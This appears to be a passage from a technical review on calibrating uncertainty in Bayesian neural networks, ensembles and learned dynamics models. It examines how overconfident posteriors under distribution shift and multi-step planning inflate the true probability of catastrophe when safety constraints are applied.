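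To illustrate the reversal with invented numbers, suppose the estimate for some action depends on two later predictions with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the corresponding entries of $B$ are 1 and −0.5. The shared penalty is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, which is a bonus. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the independent penalty is $\sqrt{1 + 2.25} = 1.8$. Ghasemipour and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random datasets with linear models, and in 221 of them at least one state and action received a bonus. A pessimistic safety critic adds the spread to the predicted cost, so shared targets could lower its predicted cost in the same way.

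The choice between shared and independent targets made a large difference on benchmark tasks, though the two versions differed by only two lines of code. In mazes where a simulated four-legged robot has to combine parts of different recorded routes, ensembles with shared targets failed completely with either 4 or 64 members. With independent targets, an ensemble of 64 scored 72.6 on one of the hardest mazes and an ensemble of 4 scored 46.8, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier method. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights would have saved a lot of computation, since 64 separate networks trained at about an eighth of the speed of one network with 64 outputs. But they were unreliable in the mazes and failed for most settings.

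These experiments measured return, so they do not show that the spread of independent critics is calibrated. The agents performed best when they subtracted 4 or 8 standard deviations from the mean, which suggests that the spread may not be calibrated. If the critics' estimates were calibrated and Gaussian, a true value would fall more than 4 standard deviations below the mean only about 3 times in 100,000, so ordinary caution would be a poor explanation for such a large multiplier. The multiplier may be compensating for a spread that is too small, or for the policy's tendency to pick actions whose values the critics overestimate. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that when a dataset contained only expert behaviour, the ensemble needed an additional penalty on unfamiliar actions, because the critics had no examples of bad actions and could not predict their values accurately.

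### Wrong priors and likelihoods

The errors described so far come from approximating the exact posterior. A more accurate approximation would reduce them, but it would not correct a wrong prior or a wrong likelihood (the probability of the data given the weights). Designers of BNNs usually choose the prior and likelihood for convenience.

The choice of prior can make a network grossly underconfident. A common prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with variance 1. Foong and colleagues calculate that, for a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this implies a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 in the output, while the normalised data vary by about 1. They warn that such a prior and a poor approximation might together happen to produce useful uncertainty estimates. In that case, improving the approximation alone could make the estimates worse.

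The likelihood matters at least as much, because it determines how quickly the posterior narrows. When an agent estimates an average from $n$ observations with noise of standard deviation $s$, its posterior standard deviation is about $s/\sqrt{n}$. An agent that assumes $s = 1$ when the true value is 3 understates its uncertainty by a factor of three, however many observations it collects.

van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, looked for such errors in deep Q-learning, where an agent learns a Q-function with a neural network. They used a test from supervised learning that raises the posterior to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a temperature. At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures concentrate it around the most probable weights, and at $T = 0$ only a single best estimate remains. In the doorway example, $T = 0.5$ would reduce the 5% chance of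 a locked door to 0.28%. If the model were right and the computation accurate, cooling should do no good on average.

Van der Vaart and colleagues found that agents earned more reward at lower temperatures in four miniature Atari games, even in Breakout, for which they had tuned the settings at $T = 1$. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect. An ensemble of best estimates also outperformed the posterior on Deep Sea. This is surprising because Deep Sea is designed to require exploration, and an agent that understates its uncertainty should explore less.

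To find the cause, van der Vaart and colleagues examined the model's assumptions separately. They trained ordinary Q-networks in 18 environments and found that extreme weights were much more common than they would be under a Gaussian prior. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted the weights better, and using it as the prior raised performance without further tuning. A prior learned from the weights of networks trained in other environments raised performance further and almost closed the gap between $T = 1$ and $T = 0$ in three of the four games.

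The likelihood was harder to improve. The usual choice treats the difference between a prediction and its bootstrapped target as Gaussian noise. Statistical tests rejected this assumption in every environment examined, and the shape of the errors varied widely across environments and during training. When van der Vaart and colleagues fitted a likelihood to the errors of a trained agent, the uncooled posterior outperformed the best estimate in three games, as theory predicts. In the remaining game the agent learned nothing, and overall these agents received much less reward than those with only an improved prior. A sharply peaked likelihood may be difficult to optimise even when it describes the errors accurately.

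The assumptions may not account for the whole effect. The agents approximated the posterior with ten parallel chains of a sampling method, and the evidence that such samplers are accurate enough comes mainly from supervised learning. Still, changing the prior improved the results while the sampler stayed the same, which is good evidence that the model was part of the problem. The results also show a conflict between reward and calibration. A designer who tunes the temperature for return would choose a low one, which shrinks the agent's uncertainty. Any safety constraint that used the same posterior would then rely on this smaller uncertainty estimate.

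## What happens to calibration outside the training data

Researchers usually test a model's calibration on data held out at random from its training set. Good calibration on that data is weak evidence of good calibration in unfamiliar states, where measured calibration is generally worse and a safety constraint matters most.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A dynamics model takes a state and an action as its input $x$ and predicts the next state $y$. Distribution shift can change how often each input occurs, $p(x)$, or what follows from it, $p(y \mid x)$. In covariate shift, only $p(x)$ changes, as when a delivery robot that learned to drive in wide corridors moves to narrow ones with the same floor. If someone waxes the floor, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, because the same action in the same state has a different result. A robot that can't sense the wax can detect this change only by slipping.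 *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) calls a change in $p(y \mid x)$ conditional shift and points out that no check on the inputs can detect a shift that leaves them unchanged.

An agent also causes shift by changing its own policy. The environment stays the same, so this is covariate shift for the dynamics model, but its effects build up along a trajectory. If a new policy departs from the recorded behaviour on 1% of steps, 63% of its 100-step trajectories contain at least one departure, after which the agent may be in states that the data do not cover. The departures are also not random. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained inside a model searches for actions with high predicted return, so it can find and exploit the model's errors.

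Even a safety filter shifts the data, because it replaces actions it predicts to be unsafe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes such a filter, and its theorem assumes that trajectories in use are statistically interchangeable with those in the calibration set. The paper concedes that this assumption can fail if the calibration set contains no recovery actions. The filter then steers the robot with manoeuvres for which nobody has measured the model's errors.

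### Why data are scarce near a catastrophe

Data collected by careful operators contain few accidents. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a published dynamics model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and the data released with it. The data cover ten 20-second episodes, and the column that marks early termination (after a fall, for example) is zero in all 10,000 rows.

Ten episodes without a fall don't rule out a high fall rate. If each episode independently ends in a fall with probability $p$, the chance of ten clean episodes is $(1-p)^{10}$, which stays above 5% for any $p$ up to about 26%. Ruling out a fall rate above 2% at the same level of confidence would take 149 clean episodes. Even then, the bound would apply only to the policy that produced the recording, not to one that walks faster or closer to the stairs.

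Predictions near a catastrophe therefore depend mostly on how a model extrapolates. Lawal and colleagues illustrate this with the heating load of buildings, which rises with the area of glass. They trained models on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested them at 40%. Averaged over buildings in one run, the true load was 25.4 kWh/m². A method based on decision trees predicted 22.8, the value it had learned at 25%, because trees' predictions are constant beyond their last split. A Gaussian process fell back towards its prior mean and predicted 21.9, with a wider interval. An ensemble of ReLU networks, which extrapolate linearly, predicted 24.5.

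The straight line worked well because the load kept rising. It would work badly at a cliff, where a network trained only on the level ground before the edge would predict more level ground beyond it. An ensemble might give no warning of this because, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes, the calculation of disagreement doesn't compare a new input with the training inputs.

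### Measuring calibration

For a continuous prediction, the simplest measure is interval coverage, the fraction of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. With calibrated Gaussian predictions, about 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. However, intervals can have high coverage and still be too wide to be useful. On a dataset about ship propulsion, one of Lawal and colleagues' Gaussian processes covered every test point with intervals twice as wide as the range of the data. The researchers therefore also used the Winkler score, where lower is better. For a 95% interval, the score is the interval's width, plus 40 times the distance from the interval to the outcome if the outcome falls outside it.

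For probabilities of classes or events, a popular measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_s$ by their stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of predictions that were correct:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big| .$$

If a model makes all its predictions with 90% confidence and 70% of them are correct, its ECE is 0.2. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can reach an ECE of zero without being informative, by predicting the overall frequency of each class for every input.

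Proper scoring rules avoid this, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The negative log-likelihood is $-\ln$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. They respond very differently to errors about rare events. Suppose the true chance of a fall is 1% and a model puts it at 0.1%:

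| Expected score (lower is better) | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap, as in ECE | 0 | 0.009 |
| Brier score | 0.00990 | 0.00998 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The model understates the risk tenfold, yet its calibration gap would be considered excellent in most papers, and its Brier score is less than 1% worse than if it had predicted the true risk. Its log-likelihood is 25% worse. Ovadia and colleagues list log-likelihood's potential to overemphasise the tails as a drawback, but that sensitivity is useful for a constraint on rare accidents. A designer can learn almost nothing from a low average ECE about whether a model can support a 1% limit.

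### Ranking errors and sizing them

An uncertainty estimate can rank predictions by reliability, and it can indicate how large their errors are likely to be. These uses are separate, because dividing every standard deviation by ten would leave the ranking unchanged but make the predicted intervals cover far fewer of the true values.

An alarm that stops the robot when disagreement passes a threshold only requires uncertainty estimates to be ranked correctly, since the designer can set the threshold by trial. A chance constraint also requires their size to be correct, because it converts the standard deviation into a probability. Suppose a model predicts that a robot will stop 2 metres short of an edge, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the error is Gaussian, the chance of going over the edge is about 0.003%. If the standard deviation should have been 1 metre, the chance is 2.3%.

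Two common measures of ranking are Spearman's rank correlation and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Spearman's correlation between uncertainty and error is 1 when the two orders agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Classifiers under graded corruption

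The standard reference on calibration under shift is the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. They compared plain networks, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, ensembles of ten, and versions that applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. They also tested temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's confidence to match held-out data. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) and newsgroup posts, and predicted clicks from 37 million advertising records.

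To control the amount of shift, they rotated or moved the digits and distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. In the advertising data, they replaced a growing share of the category labels with random ones. For the newsgroups, they tested on posts from topics absent from training.

For every method, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell as the shift grew. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low under small shifts but not under large ones, and on the advertising data it gave a worse Brier score than the unscaled network. Most methods trained on digits were also highly confident about images that contained no digits.

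Ensembles did best on most measures, and their lead tended to grow with the shift. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the original networks under medium and large shifts, so the lead did not come merely from having more parameters. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. However, variational inference did best on MNIST, though it was hard to train on larger problems, and dropout overtook ensembles on the advertising data once more than 60% of the labels were random.

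Later work gives more mixed support for ensembles. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) trained 420 classifiers, some fine-tuned from large pretrained models, and cites conflicting evidence on whether ensembles are better calibrated than their own members. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still calls ensembles the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage narrows once the members are properly calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models of satellite images under simulated cloud. Temperature scaling left one model's ECE at 0.40 under severe cloud, and ensembles helped only partly. A Gaussian-process output layer did better, roughly halving the overconfidence.

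### Regression and dynamics models

A dynamics model predicts continuous quantities, so the regression benchmark by Lawal and colleagues is closer to an agent's problem. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, using 95% intervals. Under soft shift, the test points were concentrated at one end of a physical variable's range, such as temperature, but overlapped the training data. Under hard shift, the test points in five datasets lay entirely beyond the training range, and those in the other two came from a new regime, such as an engine fault absent from training. The table gives the average coverage of four of the methods.

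| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Variational BNN | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

On a random split, the three neural methods looked almost perfectly calibrated. Under hard shift, the ensemble's intervals missed 40% of outcomes, eight times the stated rate. Most of the loss of coverage came from extrapolation. Across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, coverage averaged 0.46 in the five datasets that required extrapolation and 0.81 in the other two.

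Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in interval quality between these methods under hard shift, although a test on seven datasets has little power. Tuning did not solve the problem either, since improvements on data like the training data had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with improvements under hard shift. This is a serious problem for choosing a method before deployment, when only data like the training data are available for tuning.

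The ensemble's ranking of predictions by uncertainty degraded much less than its coverage. Under hard shift, the rank correlation between interval width and error had a median of 0.65 across datasets. The ensemble's members disagreed more where their errors were larger, but not by enough, so the intervals were too narrow.

Ensembles can be overconfident on new data partly because their members share errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a bumper beam deforms. On five held-out simulations, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered only 42.2% of outcomes. In two of the simulations, nine members agreed to within a few millimetres but were all wrong in the same direction. Five simulations is a small test, but one would expect this pattern if the members shared a bias.

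An ensemble may also attribute a bias shared by its members to noise. *Position* (2025) shows this with synthetic data that had almost no noise, where a deep ensemble overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated epistemic uncertainty. An agent using such an ensemble would treat the error as noise that more data could not reduce. A safety constraint that used only the epistemic term would also miss the error.

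Singh's study of the robot model gives the clearest example of an uncertainty estimate that ranks errors well but understates their size. RWM-U, a follow-up to the original model, trains five predictors and lowers the reward in proportion to their disagreement. Over 100-step forecasts, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. It also ranked errors better than the forecast step did, so the correlation was not only due to later predictions being worse. But only 4.6% of errors were within one predicted standard deviation, when 68% should have been. If the errors were Gaussian with a constant standard deviation, the predicted one would be about 17 times too small.

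Much of this came from an implementation detail. At each step, the released code feeds every member the average prediction of all five, so their predictions cannot diverge as errors accumulate. Ghasemipour and colleagues found a related problem in critics that share training targets. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%, but under the same Gaussian assumption the spread was still about 2.3 times too small. The members also share most of their network, and even after one step the error was larger than the spread implied.

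It is unclear how much of this overconfidence comes from distribution shift. Singh could not establish which data the published model was trained on, so the test episodes may have resembled its training data, in which case the model was overconfident even without a shift. The study also covers only one robot with one gait, and Singh did not train a policy. RWM-U is not presented as producing calibrated intervals. A designer who uses disagreement only as a penalty can correct a constant error in its size by changing the penalty's weight, but a chance constraint has no such weight. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes calibrated uncertainty in models that predict many steps ahead as largely unsolved.

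### Accurate inference under covariate shift

If overconfidence came only from crude approximations, a more accurate posterior should hold up better under shift. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampling method that served as a reference for Foong and colleagues. The experiments used up to 512 specialised processors, and sampling the posterior of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training through the data. The sampled posterior predicted well on ordinary images and poorly on corrupted ones:

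| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explained the drop. In MNIST, the corner pixels are always black, which the network receives as zeros. The first-layer weights on these pixels get multiplied by zero, so they have no effect on any prediction about the training data. If $w$ is such a weight and the prior treats it as independent of the others, the likelihood is the same for every value of $w$ and Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged:

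$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(\text{data} \mid w)\,p(w) \;\propto\; p(w).$$

If a corner pixel is zero in every training image, the data give no information about its weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior. When noise lights up that pixel at test time, each network drawn from the posterior multiplies it by a random weight and passes the result on to the next layer. Ordinary training with weight decay looks for the single most probable set of weights, so it sets the pixel's weights to zero and the network ignores it. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem affects any linear combination of inputs that stays at zero throughout training. On the strongest version of a corruption that pixelates images, the sampled posterior was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the single most probable network.

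These figures measure accuracy, so they do not show that the posterior was overconfident. The posterior correctly treated the weight as unknown, but calibration is difficult because the prior alone determines how much uncertainty this adds. Suppose an input to a linear model was zero throughout training and its weight has prior variance $\alpha^2$. If the input now takes the value $c$, it adds $c^2\alpha^2$ to the predictive variance. More training data with the input at zero would not change that term, so it is the right size only if the prior variance is.

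Ignoring unfamiliar input can be worse for safety, even though it gave higher accuracy here. Suppose a robot has a water sensor that read zero throughout training. Weight decay drives the weights on that sensor to zero in every member of an ensemble, so when the sensor first detects water, neither the predictions nor the disagreement between members changes. Without weight decay, the weights would keep their random initial values, and the members would disagree by an amount that depends on the initialisation. Pixel noise carries no information, so ignoring it helps a classifier, but ignoring the sensor would make the robot miss the hazard. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with small variance in the directions that the training data do not cover. This prior improved accuracy under corruption, but it would also weaken the robot's response to the sensor.

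### Evidence that uncertainty rises with shift

The sampled posterior that did badly on corrupted images still separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, its AUC was 0.857 for separating CIFAR-10 images from similar photographs of other objects and 0.881 for separating them from pictures of house numbers. Deep ensembles scored 0.853 on both. In Ovadia and colleagues' newsgroup test, ensembles were the only method whose predictions were consistently less confident for posts from new topics.

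These methods are not always overconfident either. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that every model it tested overestimated its uncertainty on ordinary test data from one of two regression datasets. Under distribution shift, deep ensembles had the best log-likelihood, but a single network was better calibrated on that dataset.

Some agents use ensemble disagreement only to detect when predictions may be unreliable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that ensemble members converge on the same predictions where there are data and differ elsewhere. It describes a method that restricts simulated experience to states and actions where the model is sufficiently certain. The threshold is a heuristic set from the training data, so the method works without the uncertainty equalling a probability, provided that agreement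 indicates accuracy. *Biased Dreams* (2026) notes that inferring accuracy from agreement assumes the network can represent the true dynamics.

The ranking can also weaken with distance from the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) studied DreamerV3, an agent that plans with a compressed representation of its environment. Ensemble disagreement ranked errors well near the training data and less well further away. Vakalis then combined disagreement with a measure of how well the training data covered each input. In both tests on held-out data, the combined score ranked errors worse than before, while disagreement alone remained informative.

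## How an understated posterior changes the predicted chance of catastrophe

A planner that relies on a model's understated standard deviation leaves too small a margin around a hazard. Understating the standard deviation by half can multiply the risk by 4 or by nearly 9,000, depending on how strict the risk limit is. Planning over many steps can also make the predicted spread far too small, even if the posterior is exact.

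### One prediction and its safety margin

Take again the robot that has to stop short of an edge, now with a predicted distance $\mu$ to spare and a Gaussian error of standard deviation $\sigma$. It goes over the edge with probability $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$. To keep this probability at or below a limit $\varepsilon$, the robot needs a margin:

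$$\mu \ge z_\varepsilon\,\sigma, \qquad \text{where } \Phi(-z_\varepsilon) = \varepsilon .$$

For a limit of 1%, $z_\varepsilon$ is 2.33, so the robot must plan to stop at least 2.33 standard deviations from the edge. *State space models vs. multi-step predictors in predictive control* (Köhler, Wabersich and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of this rule for linear systems under model predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. The margin is proportional to the standard deviation of the predicted state in the direction of the constraint.

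If the true standard deviation is $k\sigma$, a robot that stops exactly at its margin has an actual risk of $\Phi(-z_\varepsilon/k)$.

| Nominal risk | Margin in stated standard deviations | Actual risk, true deviation 1.2 times larger | 2 times larger | 5 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 8.5% | 21% | 37% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.6% | 12% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.50% | 6.1% | 27% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.0037% | 0.87% | 17% |

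With the true deviation at twice the stated one, the actual risk is 12 times the nominal risk at a limit of 1%, 61 times at 0.1% and about 8,700 times at one in a million. The relative error grows because the tail of a Gaussian falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$. The ratio of actual to nominal risk is therefore about

$$k\,\exp\!\Big[\tfrac{z^2}{2}\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{k^2}\Big)\Big],$$

which increases exponentially with the square of the margin. Small errors matter too. A standard deviation that is 1% too small raises the actual risk by about 6% of its value at a limit of 1%, and by about 26% at one in a million.

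A stricter limit still makes the robot safer, but the actual risk falls by less than the nominal risk. In the example, tightening the limit from 0.1% to one in a million cuts the nominal risk a thousandfold but the actual risk only sevenfold. If the standard deviation is half the right size, the designer would have to set the limit at about 1.6 in a million to get an actual risk of 1%.

An error in the predicted mean is a separate source of risk. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) gives an example in which a planner estimates a mean from samples and then sets its margin as if the estimate were exact. The plan has a 50% chance of violating the constraint, however many samples the planner has, because the estimate is as likely to be too optimistic as too cautious and the planner goes right up to the margin. More samples only reduce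 the size of the excess risk.

The Gaussian shape is a further assumption. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (2025) compared ways of setting the margin in three simulated tasks with a 5% limit on the probability of violation. Gaussian margins stayed within the limit in two of the tasks. In the third, which had Student-t noise, they led to a violation probability of 10% at the worst time step. These violations came from a wrong model of the noise, but a heavy-tailed posterior would cause the same problem.

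### An unknown that stays the same over many steps

Suppose a robot takes many steps to reach a hazard and drifts sideways by the same unknown distance $\theta$ at every step. Its belief about $\theta$ is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. After $N$ steps the robot is off course by $N\theta$, so the standard deviation of its position is $Ns$. If a planner instead draws a new drift from the same belief at each step, it adds up $N$ independent errors, which partly cancel, and the standard deviation grows only to $\sqrt{N}\,s$.

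At $N = 25$ the correct standard deviation is $25s$, but the planner uses $5s$. Its margin for a nominal risk of 1% is $11.6s$, less than half the true standard deviation, so the actual risk is 32%. The same formula gives an actual risk of 12% after 4 steps and 41% after 100. A better posterior would not help, because the belief about the drift is already exact. The planner has treated epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric, as the mean model did with repeated pushes on the locked door.

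The calculation assumes that the unknown is identical at every step, that errors add up linearly and that the robot never corrects its course. Real errors vary from place to place, but a weak connection between them is enough to matter. If the errors at any two steps have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation is

$$s\sqrt{N\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)} .$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ and 25 steps, this is $9.2s$, nearly twice what the planner assumes, so a nominal 1% risk is actually about 10%.

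Course correction reduces the error. If a controller leaves a fraction $a$ of the displacement uncorrected at each step, both standard deviations level off instead of growing forever, and the correct one ends up larger by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+a)/(1-a)}$. The factor is 1.7 for a controller that removes half the displacement at each step, which turns the nominal 1% into 9%, and 6.2 for one that removes only 5%.

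Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, simulated 20,000 trajectories of systems of this second kind, with some noise added. Redrawing the unknown at each step gave a much smaller spread than keeping it fixed. They used the example to criticise a common way of predicting with Gaussian processes, which treats each evaluation of the unknown function as independent of the last, although the function's values at nearby states are usually highly correlated. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, also concluded that earlier work on propagating uncertainty had wrongly assumed that successive states are independent.

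Planners can also overstate the spread of outcomes. *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2024) uses an open-loop formulation, in which the planner fixes all its future actions in advance and lets the uncertainty accumulate. This can overstate the spread because a controller that observes the state and replans will correct some of the error. Redrawing an unknown parameter at each step can have the same effect. If a robot's wheels are slightly larger than its model specifies, the resulting error in distance cancels when it drives ten steps out and ten steps back, but a planner that redraws the wheel size at each step would predict a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}\,s$. There is no reason to expect overestimates and underestimates of the spread to offset each other in a given task.

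Several methods keep the unknown fixed, but they have drawbacks. Hewing and colleagues draw one simulated state at a time and update the Gaussian process on each draw before making the next. This gives exact samples, but the computation grows with the cube of the planning horizon. In their examples, sampling an approximate version of the whole function from just ten simple components gave almost indistinguishable results. A formula that linearises the model requires less computation and was nearly perfect for an unknown offset, but it made significant errors for an unknown multiplier. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) warns that sampling whole trajectories becomes difficult over long horizons.

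Another option is to predict the state $k$ steps ahead directly, without predicting the states in between. Köhler and colleagues show that this makes errors in the estimated parameters easier to account for. The two approaches lead to identical plans if the dynamics are known, so direct prediction has an advantage only when the model is learned. The direct predictor needs more parameters, and their number grows in proportion to $k$.

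### How ensemble and dropout planners draw their models

Planners based on neural networks face the same choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planner that uses an ensemble of five networks. PETS simulates each candidate plan with 20 particles, copies of the current state that it moves forward through the model. Each particle keeps the same network for the whole trajectory in the version called TS∞, and gets a randomly chosen network at every step in the version called TS1.

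If the networks disagree about a constant drift, the spread of the particles is proportional to $N$ under TS∞ and to $\sqrt{N}$ under TS1. Chua and colleagues intended TS1 to limit the spread in this way, by preventing differences between networks from compounding. They also note that TS∞ treats the dynamics as unchanging over time, which the true dynamics presumably are. TS∞ also lets the planner separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty over a whole trajectory.

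In their experiments on four simulated control tasks, the type of model had a large effect on performance, while more advanced ways of propagating uncertainty brought only minor improvements. This is weak evidence about safety, because the planner replanned after every action and maximised average reward, which is much less sensitive to the tails than a 1% limit is. Counting failures among 20 particles also could not have measured a 1% risk, since an event that rare would be absent from all 20 in 82% of simulations.

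The code for the robot model that Singh examined uses a third scheme, which feeds every network the ensemble's average prediction. In the drift example, the networks' predictions then differ only because of the latest step, so their spread never grows.

| How the planner simulates 25 steps of constant drift | Predicted standard deviation | Actual risk at a nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One network for the whole trajectory | $25s$ | 1% |
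| A new network at each step | $5s$ | 32% |
| All networks restart from the average | $s$ | 46% |

Keeping the weights fixed throughout a simulation does not always preserve the correlation of model errors over time. PILCO, an algorithm that plans with a Gaussian process, ignores this correlation and so understates its uncertainty about later states. *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, by Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, introduces Deep PILCO to correct this. Deep PILCO uses a dropout network and gives each particle one dropout mask for the whole simulation. But at every step, the algorithm as printed also fits a Gaussian to the particles and draws new positions from it.

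In the drift example, this second operation cancels the effect of the first. A particle whose network drifts strongly to the left should be further left than the others by the next step, but its new position comes from the common Gaussian regardless of its network. The variance then grows by $s^2$ per step, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{N}\,s$ again. Gal and colleagues found the Gaussian fit crucial for learning, because it penalises policies whose predicted outcomes split into separate groups, often just before a loss of control. Deep PILCO reached a 25% lower cost than PILCO on the cart-pole swing-up task. As with PETS, that result concerns performance, so a designer who adds a safety constraint cannot assume that the simulation that learned best also predicts the right spread.

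### How close the approximate posterior must be

If the planner draws the weights once per trajectory, there is a simple limit on how much harm an inaccurate posterior can do. Let $f(\theta)$ be the probability of failure when the environment behaves according to weights $\theta$. The nominal risk is the average of $f$ over the belief, so for an exact posterior $p$ and an approximation $q$,

$$\big|E_q[f]-E_p[f]\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)} .$$

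TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same set of weights. The first inequality holds because $f$ lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case, $f$ equals 1 wherever $p$ is larger than $q$ and 0 everywhere else, and the two risks differ by exactly the total variation distance. The second inequality is Pinsker's inequality.

Certifying that the two risks differ by at most 0.1 percentage points would require a divergence below $2 \times 0.001^2$, or two millionths of a nat. Variational inference rarely comes close to this. For the pair of weights with a correlation of 0.9, the best factorised fit has a divergence of 0.83 nats, which allows a difference of up to 64 percentage points, and real networks have many thousands of weights. A designer also could not check the condition, because nobody can compute the divergence.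 Formal certificates that bound a Bayesian neural network's risk under $q$ do not remove the gap between the two risks.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the doorway example, leaving out the 5% chance of a lock produces a divergence of 0.051 nats. The formula allows an error of up to 16 percentage points at that divergence, but the true error is 5. The gap can be much larger for neural networks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer of 50 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the posterior contains $50!$ equivalent copies of each solution. An approximation that matches one copy exactly and omits the rest has a divergence of about 148 nats from the posterior, yet it predicts exactly the same risk.

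The requirement cannot be relaxed much, though, without knowing how failure depends on the weights. If the approximation shifts only the mean of a single Gaussian weight, a divergence of three millionths of a nat is enough to change the probability of some event by 0.1 percentage points. The guarantee also weakens if the planner redraws the weights at each step. Over $T$ steps, the allowed difference can be up to $T$ times as large, and it is measured against the prediction from redrawing weights from the exact posterior at each step, which is itself wrong.

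An error of 0.1 percentage points is tolerable when the limit is 5%, but at a limit of one in a million it would allow the actual risk to be a thousand times too high. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derive bounds on the ratio of the two probabilities instead. Their upper bound for an event $A$ can be written, for any $\alpha > 1$, as

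$$p(A) \;\le\; \Big(E_q\big[(p/q)^{\alpha}\big]\Big)^{1/\alpha}\; q(A)^{\,1-1/\alpha} .$$

The first factor is large if $p$ is much greater than $q$ somewhere, and a higher $\alpha$ gives such places more weight. The second factor is small if the event is rare under $q$, but not as small as the event's probability under $q$. One then picks the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest bound.

For a Gaussian prediction with half the true standard deviation, and an event with a nominal probability of one in a million, this ratio bound limits the actual probability to about 8.5%. Total variation limits it only to 32%. The actual risk at the robot's edge is 0.87%. At a nominal probability of 1%, total variation gives the tighter limit, 33% compared with 60% from the ratio bound. Both bounds are so loose because they must hold for every event with the given nominal probability.

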